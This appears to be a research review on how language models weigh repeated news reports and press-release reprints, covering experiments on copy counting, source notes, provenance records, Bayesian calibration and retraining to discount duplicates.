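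There were 320 claims, 80 of each of four kinds: lies about invented people, truths about invented people, lies about familiar facts, and genuine updates to familiar facts. The judges were Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without any report, the judges accepted at most 1 percent of the lies about invented people. With reports, they accepted these shares, in percent:

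| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three wordings | Three copies and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6 | 71 | 34 | 74 |
| phi4 | 21 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93 | 100 | 100 | 79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64 | 76 | 100 | 0 |

Believing a lie in this test is not necessarily a mistake in reasoning. Nothing in the prompt distinguished the lies about invented people from the truths, and the judges accepted both at nearly the same rates. Newspapers usually get birthplaces right, so Gemini Flash had some reason to believe a single report. Believing Tarnbrook's announcement about its battery as readily would be a serious weakness. Comparing a judge's answers to one report with its answers to three is a more useful way to see whether it counts copies.

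Llama 3.2 and phi4 clearly counted copies as confirmation. When the number of reports rose from one to three, Llama changed its answer to "True" on 52 of the 80 lies and phi4 on 55, and neither changed any answer in the other direction. Gemini Pro switched to "True" on 22 lies and away from it on 12, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini Flash already accepted nearly everything with one report, so the test was unlikely to detect an effect.

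These percentages count final answers, so they can exaggerate a small change in confidence. If three copies raised a judge's confidence in every claim from 48 to 52 percent, its acceptance rate could jump from 0 to 100 percent. But forcing a choice doesn't explain the whole effect. When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it chose that answer for 68 percent of the lies after one report and only 4 percent after three copies. It accepted nearly all the rest.

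Acceptance didn't always rise with the number of copies. With ten, it fell to 44 percent for Llama and 50 percent for phi4. Prompt length doesn't explain phi4's drop, because phi4 still accepted 93 percent when three copies appeared among seven reports about other subjects. In some cases phi4 ran out of space before giving a verdict, but excluding those cases raises its acceptance only to 61 percent. Acceptance may have fallen because ten identical sentences look less like news.

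Existing knowledge gave some protection against repeated lies. Three copies raised acceptance of lies about familiar facts from 7 to 24 percent for phi4 and from 6 to 31 percent for Gemini Flash. But the judges were just as unlikely to accept genuine updates, which phi4 accepted only 20 percent of the time after three copies. A model that rejects a false release for contradicting what it learned in training may therefore reject a true one for the same reason.

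### When the note goes too far

The last column shows the results with a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. A judge that applied the note correctly should have answered as it did for a single report. Llama 3.2's and phi4's answers did not change significantly from those they gave for unlabelled copies. Gemini Flash fell from 100 to 79 percent with three copies, and to 20 percent with ten.

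After Gemini Pro saw the note that two of the three reports were copies, it accepted none of the lies, but it also accepted none of the true claims about invented people. The note was a reason to ignore the copies, but it gave no reason to doubt the first report, and Gemini Pro had believed 64 percent of the lies when it had only one report.

Suppose 80 in 100 claims of this kind are true when one newspaper reports them. If two other papers reprint each story, 80 are still true, and a judge that answers "False" every time will be wrong about all 80. It would make the same mistake with plenty of accurate news, since news agencies exist to have their stories reprinted.

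The two-way choice made Gemini Pro's over-correction look worse than it was. When "Unsure" was available, Gemini Pro chose it for 89 percent of the lies after one report and for all of them after three copies with the note, so its answers hardly differed. A system that uses a model to screen claims should therefore include an option for insufficient evidence. Otherwise, "False" could mean either that there is reason to reject a claim or only that the model can't confirm it.

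Gemini Pro also followed notes more readily when they lowered its confidence. When a note falsely described three identical copies as independent, none of the four judges became significantly more likely to accept them. But when a note described three different wordings as rewrites of one story, Gemini Pro's acceptance fell from 100 to 36 percent. This caution makes it harder for a publicist to pass off copies as separate reports, but someone could try to discredit a true story by labeling independent reports as copies.

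### What the outlet names add

In the main test, each copy came from a different outlet, so Metales and colleagues ran further tests to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of having several outlets. When all three copies came from a single outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies, compared with 71 percent when the same sentence came from three outlets, so it was responding to the variety of outlets. phi4 accepted 62 percent, about midway between its rates for a single report and for three outlets, so both repetition and variety seem to have influenced it. The change made no significant difference to either Gemini model.

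Llama's result seems to conflict with the first experiment, in which a version of the same model favoured a table that one user had posted twice, but the two experiments used different tasks. Schuster and colleagues made the models choose between two answers, and repetition could affect which one they chose. Metales and colleagues asked about one claim that nothing contradicted, and Llama could simply reject it. A test of how a model handles copies should therefore use the task the model will perform.

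The result for outlet names matters for press releases because distributors are paid to place the same release on many sites with different names. Tarnbrook's release appears on 240 differently named sites, and a model that counts names would treat them as 240 separate sources supporting its claims.

Even when the three identical copies came from Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90 to 55 percent and Gemini Pro's from 76 to 50. Three rival newsrooms are unlikely to write the same sentence independently, so the drop may be justified. When the wording differed, acceptance was at least 95 percent for both models.

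Gemini Pro otherwise performed better, but its weakness was that it accepted differently worded reports significantly more often than identical ones. A careful reader might do the same, but nobody had gathered information separately for the different versions. The trade magazine's rewrite of Tarnbrook's release would look like one of these reworded reports. Once a model learns to distrust identical text, a publicist has more reason to pay for rewriting.

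Some judges responded better to a record of where each report came from than to an instruction. Metales and colleagues replaced the note with a table that listed each outlet beside the same wire-story number. Llama's acceptance fell to 42 percent and Gemini Flash's to 49, both lower than with the note. Gemini Pro's fell to 1 percent, and phi4's hardly changed, at 88. But the researchers supplied the correct origins, which a search tool would first have to find.

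### Rewriting one argument ten times

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, tested rewording on real web pages. The test, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions on disputed subjects, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents that argue one side or the other.

Naphade recorded a model's answer to a question, then gave the model up to ten documents supporting the opposite answer. In one version the documents were different web pages, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single page. The table shows how often the models changed their answers on a sample of 200 questions, and the average number of documents it took to change them.

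| Model | Changed after different pages | Pages needed | Changed after paraphrases | Paraphrases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 1.5 | 77% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64% | 1.4 | 76% | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 1.3 | 70% | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 1.3 | 74% | 2.0 |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases of one page than after reading different pages, though it took more paraphrases to do it. For Llama, different pages were more persuasive when there were only one or two documents, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

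The comparison isn't entirely fair to the different pages. GPT-4o-mini, which sorted the documents, rated about three-quarters of them as weak evidence. One sample document on the economic effects of diamond mining is just a reference to a journal article. A model's paraphrases are probably clearer than many extracts from the web, which could explain part of the gap. The gaps of 6 to 12 points are also modest for a sample of 200 questions, although all four are in the same direction.

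Opposing evidence reduced the effect. When Naphade began with one document on each side, the models changed their answers less often and extra paraphrases had less influence. Still, Llama was the only model for which different pages consistently had more influence than paraphrases. A search about a new product may find no opposing evidence. If every page about Tarnbrook's battery is based on the release, the model has no conflicting report to make it more cautious.

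Telling the models to reason step by step barely changed their answers. Llama also could not reliably identify what had influenced its answer. When Naphade asked which document would change its answer most if removed, Llama was right on 26 percent of the questions. Guessing would have been right about 11 percent of the time, since each question had about nine documents.

### Repetition or assertion

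In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) had six small models answer questions, then showed them six unsourced lines asserting a wrong answer. The models abandoned 66.5 percent of their correct answers, compared with 10.3 percent when the researchers only asked them to check again. Paraphrasing the six lines made almost no difference.

Hu and Qu conclude that repeated text can act like a majority. But in a follow-up with two of the models, one bare line overturned 92 percent of correct answers, while six identical lines overturned only 75 percent. This suggests that most of the effect came from having a confident statement in the prompt, and that repeating it made it less effective. When the lines had named speakers, the rate rose from 51 percent with one speaker to 63 percent with six. So even after the reprints of a press release are removed, the one remaining copy may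 still be too persuasive.

Repetition also seems to matter less when a model only has to find an answer. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, asked four small models about fictional events, using documents that did not contradict each other. Llama 3.1 8B answered 72.6 percent of the questions correctly with one document, 72.1 percent with five copies of it, and 71.6 percent with five paraphrases. With five documents from different genres, such as news, blogs and encyclopedias, it answered 87.8 percent correctly.

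The improvement from different genres probably came from giving the model more chances to find a form of the answer it could use. It doesn't show that the model recognised independent confirmation, because all the documents described the same invented events and no reporter had investigated any of them. A company that turned its press release into a blog post and an encyclopedia-style profile might get the same benefit.

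### Newer models and real releases

These experiments leave out much of what a model would see in a real search. Schuster and colleagues used tables and didn't allow the models to reason before answering. The judges in the other main experiment read single sentences, without dates, credit lines or the rest of the article. Such details could help a model recognise a press release, but a polished article could also make the claim more convincing. Using invented facts also removes a safeguard, because a model can often tell when a real claim is implausible. Neither experiment told the models what a speaker stood to gain, so the results concern copying and provide little evidence about how models discount self-interested claims.

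Most of the models are also old. The Gemini 2.5 models date from 2025, and Google has since released Gemini 4. Larger size alone doesn't seem to remove the bias, since the 13 models that preferred repeated tables included two with 70 billion parameters or more. Later training may help. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested whether signs of authority changed which papers eight models recommended. These signs changed GPT-5.4's choice in 22.4 percent of cases, compared with 37.6 percent for the older GPT-4o-mini and 49.7 percent for Mistral 7B. A strong instruction to judge the papers by their content reduced the effect in all eight models. But this test measures deference to authority, so a model could improve at it and still count copies as confirmation.

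A model may recognise a problem and still fail to act on it. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) gave twelve models suggested answers from outside sources. In one set of logic problems, models that had correctly rejected an answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93 to 100 percent of the time when solving the problem. Similarly, a model could correctly identify ten articles as reprints when asked, yet give them too much weight in its answer, so a developer would need to test both whether it identifies reprints and how much weight it gives them.

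The newest models pose a different risk because they can follow instructions about sources very closely. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed an instruction to count each source once even when this meant discarding useful evidence. If a reporter starts from Tarnbrook's release and then interviews two installers, a model that treats the article as another copy of the release will ignore what the installers said.

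## Telling a model that its reports share a source

A search system that has traced several articles to one press release can give the model this information before it answers. Whether this helps depends on whether the model uses the information and whether the system's instructions assign the articles the right weight. Researchers tested both in autumn 2026, with medical papers and with invented reports whose exact value as evidence they could calculate.

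### Two papers from one trial

Clinical trials are useful for this kind of test because one trial often produces several papers, and its registration number shows which papers belong together. Reviewers who follow the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to combining medical evidence, link all the papers from a study and count them as one study. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models do the same.

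One of their claims was that the drug erenumab reduces the frequency of migraines in adults with episodic migraine. The model began with the main paper from a trial called STRIVE. The two candidates for further evidence were a later analysis of the STRIVE data and the main paper from ARISE, a separate trial. In one task, GPT-5.5 saw both candidates and had to pick the one that added independent evidence. It picked ARISE in all 10 calls, five with the papers in each order. In another task, run in separate conversations, it saw the first STRIVE paper with only one candidate, judged how well the evidence supported the claim, and marked whether there was independent corroboration. When that candidate was the later STRIVE analysis, GPT-5.5 marked independent corroboration in all five calls.

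It did the same with claims about an asthma drug and a class of kidney drugs. Repeated calls with one prompt aren't separate cases, so the 15 calls tested only three claims. GPT-5.5 did recognise plain repetition. In all 45 control calls, which either repeated a passage or added nothing, it found nothing new.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts. The prompt defined independence and ruled out follow-up papers from the same study when GPT-5.5 had to pick the independent paper, but it left "independent corroboration" undefined when GPT-5.5 had to judge the claim. GPT-5.5 may have taken the phrase to mean support from another paper, though somebody who asks a chatbot about Tarnbrook's battery won't define independence either.

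When the researchers told GPT-5.5 that papers from one trial can add detail but not independent corroboration, it no longer made the error on the kidney claim in any of five calls. The much smaller Qwen3-4B still made the error in all five.

For two later claims, about early HIV treatment and a lung cancer treatment, Krishna and colleagues told the models to group the papers by study before judging, and showed a label for each study. On each claim, GPT-5.5 went from making the error in 4 of 5 calls to making it in none. It still credited the separate trial in every call, so the improvement wasn't just a general reluctance to see corroboration. Gemini 2.5 Pro had responded worse to the one-source note, which led it to reject true claims along with false ones. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B still made the error in every call. Ministral 3 8B stopped making it on the lung cancer claim but gave no usable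 answers on the HIV claim.

News articles have no equivalent of a trial's registration number, so a copy detector would have to label the articles that share a source. A model that relied on a wrong label would repeat the detector's error.

### Recognising a source's record and using it

The gap between recognising information about a source and using it also appears when sources disagree. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models on 500 scenarios they had written. In one test, two sources gave conflicting reports about, for example, a schedule or a location. One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the records, kept everything else the same, and measured how far the model's choices moved towards the source that now had the better record.

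A source that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin. If nothing else separates the sources, a model that has to choose should always side with the better record, and the swap should move its choices by 100 percentage points. Some of the results were:

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Shift in choices after the swap, in points |
|---|---|---|
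| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

The records had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choice, but a developer who only asked these models which source was more reliable would conclude that they were all equally good at judging sources.

Qwen3.5-27B hardly responded to the records, but it did respond to where reports came from. Repeating a report moved its choices by 2 points, adding a second speaker who passed on the same observation moved them by 6, and adding one who had made a separate observation moved them by 59. That is close to how a careful reader would behave, and much better than how the models that preferred a social media user's answer because its table appeared twice behaved. Qwen3.5-27B probably did better because Zhang and colleagues spelled out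 who had observed what, which a page of search results seldom does.

Zhang and colleagues tried to make three Qwen models use the information they had about sources. Restating that information at the end of the prompt raised the effect of the swap from 1 to 26 points in Qwen3.5-27B and from 5 to 14 in Qwen3.6-27B. Arranging it as a structured record had no clear further effect. Adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to about 65 points in both models. The third model, which has only 9 billion parameters, did not use the records in any of the tests, though the rule made it more sensitive to whether reports shared an origin. This suggests that labelling a page as a press release in a search tool may achieve little unless the prompt also explains how the label should affect the answer.

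Kawada and Kellis looked for the cause inside the models. In a Llama model, they could tell from its internal activity whether it had judged a suggested answer to be valid, but changing that activity had almost no effect on its answer. In a Gemma model, the same kind of change did alter the answer. So a model can contain a correct judgement that has almost no effect on its answer.

### What three reports from one source are worth

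A model that does use information about shared sources still needs to know how much to discount the reports, since many reports are only partly independent. Suppose three reporters visit Tarnbrook's laboratory on different days and each reads the instruments. A badly calibrated meter could mislead all three, but a mistake by one reporter would not affect the other two.

Shao and colleagues built a test in which such reports have an exact value. Two sources each form an opinion on whether a claim is true or false, and each opinion reaches the model through three reports that sometimes garble it. Every report is right 65 percent of the time. Dependence, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are right, is 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. The model receives all these numbers and the prior probability, which are enough to calculate the correct answer.

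Let *a* be the chance that a source's opinion is right and *e* the chance that a report garbles it. If all three reports from a source agree, their combined likelihood ratio is:

[*a*(1 − *e*)³ + (1 − *a*)*e*³] / [*ae*³ + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)³]

The top line adds up the two ways all three reports can be right: the source was right and no report garbled it, or the source was wrong and every report garbled it. The bottom line does the same for three wrong reports. At a dependence of 0.3, *a* is 0.749 and *e* is 0.199, so the top line divided by the bottom line is 2.87. For a single report, the ratio is 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Since 1.86 to the power of 1.70 is about 2.87, the three reports provide as much evidence as 1.70 independent ones.

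The last column below shows how far three agreeing reports should move a reader who began at 50 percent:

| Dependence | Chance that the source is right | Chance that a report garbles it | Worth in independent reports | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.350 | 3.00 | 86.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.199 | 1.70 | 74.1% |
| 0.6 | 0.688 | 0.101 | 1.27 | 68.8% |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0 | 1.00 | 65.0% |

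Tarnbrook's 240 reprints belong in the bottom row, and the three reporters in its laboratory belong somewhere above it. The value of additional reports falls quickly as dependence rises. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as an independent one would, and the third adds less than a fifth.

When the three reports split two to one, together they count as exactly one report at any level of dependence below 1, because two opposing reports cancel out. At a level of 1, the reports can't disagree, because nothing garbles them.

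### Following the rule and getting closer to the truth

Shao and colleagues asked the models for a probability, first with no advice and then with a rule that for each source they should "use only its earliest original report and count it once". They tested 744 problems at each level of dependence and measured error as the squared difference between the model's probability and the exact one.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol didn't need the rule, because they gave the exact probability almost every time without it. When given the rule, they followed it in all 744 problems at every level. Where the reports erred independently, this raised their error from practically zero to 0.044, equivalent to being off by about 21 percentage points.

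Suppose the prior odds are even and all six reports agree. If the reports err independently, the odds are 1.86 to the sixth power, or about 41 to 1, which is a probability of 97.6 percent. The rule keeps only one report from each source, so the odds fall to 3.4 to 1 and the probability to 77.5 percent. If reports from the same source always err together, 77.5 percent is correct, and a reader who counted all six would be far too confident.

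The other two commercial models reacted differently. A positive number below means that the rule reduced the model's error:

| Model | Answers that matched the rule at dependence 0, out of 744 | Improvement at dependence 0 | Improvement at dependence 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 744 | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 727 | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 165 | +0.014 | +0.003 |

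Without the rule, Haiku overcounted, treating three completely dependent reports as worth 2.9 independent ones. The rule corrected this, so Haiku did better at dependence levels of 0.6 and 1, but it did worse at 0 and 0.3, where the rule discards more information.

GPT-6 Luna had the opposite fault. It tended to repeat the prior probability from the prompt and neglect the reports. The rule moved Luna slightly away from the prior, which helped when the reports were independent, but Luna hardly ever applied the rule correctly. Of its 165 matches, 164 came in problems where the rule gave the prior as the answer. Luna's small gain when the reports were completely dependent could be chance.

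At dependence 0, then, the models that followed the rule most closely lost the most, and the one that mostly failed to follow it gained. A developer who checked only whether the models followed the rule would rank them in the wrong order. The developer has to measure how close the particular model is to the truth before and after the instruction. Kawada and Kellis likewise found that the same outside evidence can improve a weak model's answers and harm a strong one's.

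The choice of rule also matters, because a source's earliest report may disagree with its other two. Counting each source's majority once would reduce a model's average error at dependence 0 from 0.045 to 0.019. Shao and colleagues also tried a milder note, telling the models that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. The note did practically no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error at complete dependence by only 0.003, a tenth of the reduction from the rule. A strict rule suits articles that a detector has already confirmed are reprints, and the milder note is safer when some of the articles may contain their own reporting.

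Opus and Sol gave exact answers when the problems included all the numbers. In a follow-up with 998 problems, the researchers removed most of the numbers and described the dependence in words. Opus then matched the exact probability in 319 problems and Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. No model could have matched it reliably without the numbers, and news search results never include them.

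### Dividing the evidence into records

A developer can also have the search system merge all the articles based on Tarnbrook's release into a single record instead of instructing the model, assuming the model will give one record the weight of one source. Liu and colleagues found that splitting a record into four made it more persuasive. When they merged text from four separate sources into one record, the text's influence fell by 9 to 32 percentage points, even though no words were removed. A system that also merged independent reports would therefore hide real corroboration.

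Formatting caused some of this, since four records have more headings and labels than one. When Liu and colleagues kept the length and number of slots the same in every prompt and varied only how many slots held the text, the effects shrank to between 1 and 13 points.

Another of their experiments resembles a publicity campaign. For 48 pairs of fictional products, they restated one marketing brief in four passages of different genres, then showed the passages either as one record or as four. Four records were more persuasive than one for three of the models, by 10 to 27 points, but slightly less persuasive for Mistral 7B. The order of the material mattered even more. When Qwen3-8B saw four independent test reports, merging them into one record reduced their influence by 41 points in one order and increased it by 50 in the other. A developer therefore can't rely on the layout of records to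 give each source its proper weight.

Merging also depends on knowing which articles belong together. MinHash, the technique that found reprints in the CC-News sample, failed to link any of the campaign's passages. Software that compared sentences by meaning did link them, but the researchers had built the passages from templates, which probably made the task easier. They also proved that when the same words could have come from either one marketing brief or four separate tests, no program given only the words can always identify the source.

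### Supplying an outlet's reputation

A search system can also tell the model about the publisher of each page. In *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning*, Schlichtkrull (2024) collected 6,709 profiles of news outlets from Media Bias/Fact Check, a volunteer-run website that rates them. The profiles include who owns and funds an outlet, which helps a reader judge its interests, and whether fact-checkers have caught it publishing false stories.

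Schlichtkrull had GPT-4 answer disputed questions from a single web page, with and without a machine-written profile of the site. Eleven researchers compared the answers. They preferred the one written with a profile 165 times and the one without it 26 times, with 29 ties. They also rated how misleading the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 1.57 to those written with a profile and 2.58 to the others. The raters judged how the answers came across and didn't check whether GPT-4 had become more accurate. The machine-written profiles also contained only about a quarter of the facts in the volunteers' versions. Schlichtkrull also points out that a profile is itself a document that somebody has to trust.

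Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, did measure accuracy. Their test, CONFACT, has 611 claims for which a Google search returned pages on both sides. Three open-weight models, now old, answered yes or no from the five most relevant passages. The researchers supplied Media Bias/Fact Check's information either as text beside each passage or as a score that helped decide which passages the model saw. The models gave these percentages of correct answers:

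| Model | No reputation | Reputation beside each passage | Reputation used to rank passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 71.4 | 73.2 | 67.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Mistral | 77.6 | 79.9 | 75.1 |

Putting the reputation beside the passage helped a little, but using it for ranking hurt all three models. Ge and colleagues suggest that a highly rated outlet may not have the most relevant evidence, and that a single score loses most of what a profile contains. In contrast, *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) found that ranking by type of source raised precision among the top five results from 0.48 to 0.72. But the study used only 120 health documents, and its method assumed that their labels would identify the unreliable sources.

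Ratings also differ according to who produces them. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared the credibility of the pages that Google's AI answers cite with that of ordinary first-page results. The cited pages scored higher on ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, but not on a measure based on which news sites link to one another. People aren't a dependable check on the ratings either. The people who labelled pages for Ge and colleagues trusted 70 percent of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

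An outlet's reputation reflects its own reporting, not the press releases it reprints. A profile of Tarnbrook would be more useful here, covering who paid for the test, what the company gains from the result, and whether its earlier announcements turned out to be true. Projects such as *MEDIAREF* (2026), a public store of material for background checks on media sources, could help with the outlets, but a system would need a similar record for the organisations that write the releases.

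### A test on real press releases

None of these experiments was designed to test how models handle real press releases. Such a test would need claims that someone other than the issuer has since confirmed or refuted, such as a company's promise to open a factory by June. *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) examines a similar question about companies that sell shares to the public for the first time. The releases should be newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may have been trained on the outcomes.

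The researchers would have to look for true claims as deliberately as false ones, because a false announcement that caused a scandal is easier to find than a true one that nobody discussed again. CONFACT shows the problem with testing mostly false claims. The answer to 486 of its 611 questions is "No", so a model that always said "No" would be right 79.5 percent of the time. When the models answered from each passage separately and took a majority vote, they were right about as often, but they recognised hardly any of the true claims.

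Someone would then read the coverage alongside each release, as the Cardiff researchers did, and label where each article got the claim. Developers could use those labels to show a model the same claim with different kinds of support. In a worked example with invented numbers, a reader starts by giving Tarnbrook's battery claim a 20 percent chance of being true, and the release has its usual likelihood ratio of 3.

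| What the model sees | Likelihood ratio of the addition | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| The release | – | 43% |
| The release and two reprints | 1 | 43% |
| The release and an article that adds interviews with two installers | 2 | 60% |
| The release and a separate laboratory's test that confirms it | 9 | 87% |

A model that multiplies by 3 for every page would reach 87 percent after the two reprints, which is the right confidence for the separate test. A model that has learned to ignore anything resembling the release might stay at 43 percent in all four rows. Without the bottom two rows, the second model would get a perfect score.

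For real releases nobody knows the correct probabilities, but researchers can score the model against what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower scores are better. Suppose that three in every seven releases like Tarnbrook's are true, and that a model sees each one with two reprints:

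| Model's answer | Score if true | Score if false | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43%, counting the copies once | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 87%, counting every page | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 5%, distrusting all releases | 0.90 | 0.003 | 0.39 |

The model that counts every page scores best on true claims, and the model that distrusts all releases scores best on false ones, so only a test that mixes both can show that the first answer is the best policy.

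If *b* is the correct probability and *q* the model's answer, the average Brier score is:

*b*(1 − *b*) + (*q* − *b*)²

The first term is the uncertainty that remains no matter how good the model is, and the second is the model's own error. When researchers score the model on the same claims with and without an instruction, then subtract one score from the other, the first term cancels out because it is the same both times. Shao and colleagues point out that the difference therefore measures how much the instruction helped, even though *b* is unknown.

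Detecting small improvements would take many claims. About 20 claims like Tarnbrook's would usually be enough to distinguish a model that answers 87 percent from one that answers 43 percent, but distinguishing 48 percent from 43 percent would take roughly 1,600.

The test should also let the model answer "unsure", and record that separately from its probability. A model that gives a claim a 43 percent probability can sensibly tell a user it is unsure, but scoring every "unsure" as 50 percent would hide the difference between a model that had weighed the evidence and one that hadn't tried. Some of the true claims should have no source except the issuer, such as the date a company moved its head office. These would show whether a model treats the lack of a second source as evidence that a claim is false.

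Finally, the researchers could ask the model in a separate conversation which articles share a source. If it identifies the reprints correctly and still answers 87 percent, a better copy detector won't help.

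## Training models not to be swayed by copies

If a model recognises reprints but still counts them as evidence, its developer can retrain it or keep the reprints out of its input. Researchers tried both in 2026. Schuster and colleagues trained a model to answer as though a repeated table had appeared only once. Huang, Liu and colleagues, in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two models to give the mathematically correct probability. Metales and colleagues removed copies from the judging model's input without changing the model.

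### Teaching a model to ignore a repeated table

Schuster and colleagues used distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce the answers of a teacher model. Both began as the same small model, Gemma-3-4B, and only the student changed during training. Every training example had two versions. One showed two conflicting tables once each, and the other repeated one of them. They trained the student to answer both versions as the teacher answered the one without repetition.

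If U is the prompt without repetition and R the prompt with it, training minimises this loss:

loss = λ × D(teacher on U ‖ student on U) + (1 − λ) × D(teacher on U ‖ student on R)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. When there are two possible answers, and the teacher gives one probability *p* and the student gives it *q*, D is *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)]. The first half of the loss keeps the student's ordinary answers the same, and the second half penalises it for letting repetition change them. The researchers set λ to 0.2, which gives the second half four times the weight of the first.

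Suppose the teacher assigns a 70 percent probability to a newspaper's answer and 30 percent to a named person's. When the person's table appears twice, the student assigns the newspaper's answer only 40 percent. The divergence between the two is 0.18, which adds about 0.15 to the loss, and training pushes the student back towards 70 percent.

The 1,500 training examples covered 12 invented entities, with newspapers and named people as the sources. After the main training, the researchers ran 200 more steps with only the first half of the loss, to restore the student's original preferences. They then tested it on 361 other entities with government agencies and social media users, which it had not seen in training. They also gave the student their earlier instruction to assess each answer's sources, without the sentence about repetition. The results, in percentage points, were:

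| Government agency's opponent | What the score measures | Original model | Retrained model with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table without a source | Preference for the agency | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| | Shift when the opposing table appears twice | 45.9 | 9.6 |
| Social media user | Preference for the agency | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| | Shift when the opposing table appears twice | 33.2 | 7.2 |

Retraining reduced repetition bias by 79 percent in one comparison and 78 percent in the other. Before retraining, the model preferred the unsourced table to the agency's when the unsourced table was repeated. After retraining, it preferred the agency's by about 12 points despite the repetition. Its preference for the agency over a social media user who posted twice was only about 2 points.

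The student model kept 73 percent of the original preference for an agency over an unsourced table. Its preference for an agency over a social media user more than doubled, possibly because the prompt included an instruction to consider credibility.

This method preserves the teacher's ranking of sources whether or not it is sensible, because the loss uses the teacher's answers rather than correct ones. If the teacher gives too much credit to a press release on a newspaper's website, the student learns to do the same. Schuster and colleagues don't present the model's ranking as one to aim for.

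The training examples also never rewarded the student for responding to new evidence. They taught it that an extra table shouldn't change its answer, but none included a second source that had checked the fact independently. A model trained this way might ignore Tarnbrook's reprints and also undervalue a laboratory that repeated the battery test.

### Training towards the correct probability

Huang and colleagues included both kinds of report in their training. In one problem, a model has to judge whether a valve is open, starting from a 65 percent probability that it is. Ava, who has made 8 correct measurements and 2 incorrect ones, checks the valve and reports that it is open. Cleo reads Ava's report and repeats the result without taking a measurement.

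The correct answer depends on how accurate Ava is, which the model has to estimate from her record. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, a source with *c* correct and *w* incorrect measurements has an expected accuracy of (*c* + 1)/(*c* + *w* + 2), and its next report has a likelihood ratio of (*c* + 1)/(*w* + 1). Ava's ratio is 9/3 = 3. Her report raises the odds from 65 to 35 to 195 to 35, a probability of 85 percent. What should happen next depends on where the second report came from:

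| Second report that the valve is open | Likelihood ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cleo repeats Ava's result | 1 | 85% |
| Ava measures again | 2.5 | 93% |
| Ben, with 5 correct measurements and 1 incorrect, takes his own | 3 | 94% |

Ava's second measurement adds slightly less evidence than her first because both depend on the same uncertain estimate of her accuracy. If she is less reliable than her record suggests, both are weaker evidence.

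The loss has four parts:

loss = task + 4 × relay + 2 × update + order

The task part compares the model's answers on some of the prompts with the correct probabilities. The relay part penalises any change in the model's answer when a report only passes on earlier evidence. The update part penalises the model if a new measurement moves its answer by the wrong amount, including after a series of relays. The order part penalises it for changing its answer when the same measurements appear in a different order.

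Huang and colleagues built 4,000 training problems, each in 14 versions, and trained Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. For comparison, they trained the same models with the task part alone. They measured answers in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, and used problems that differed from the training set in ways such as new subjects or longer chains of relays:

| Measure | Qwen, task only | Qwen, full training | Phi, task only | Phi, full training |
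|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change after eight relays (should be 0) | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| Typical error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Share of the correct difference between a copy and a new measurement | 3% | 78% | 7% | 77% |

A change of 1.01 in log-odds would move an answer from 50 percent to 73 or 27 percent. A change of 0.09 would move it only to about 52 or 48 percent. The last row shows that, after the full training, the models responded much more to a new measurement than to a copy, even when the author and the reported result were the same. They were therefore not ignoring every additional report.

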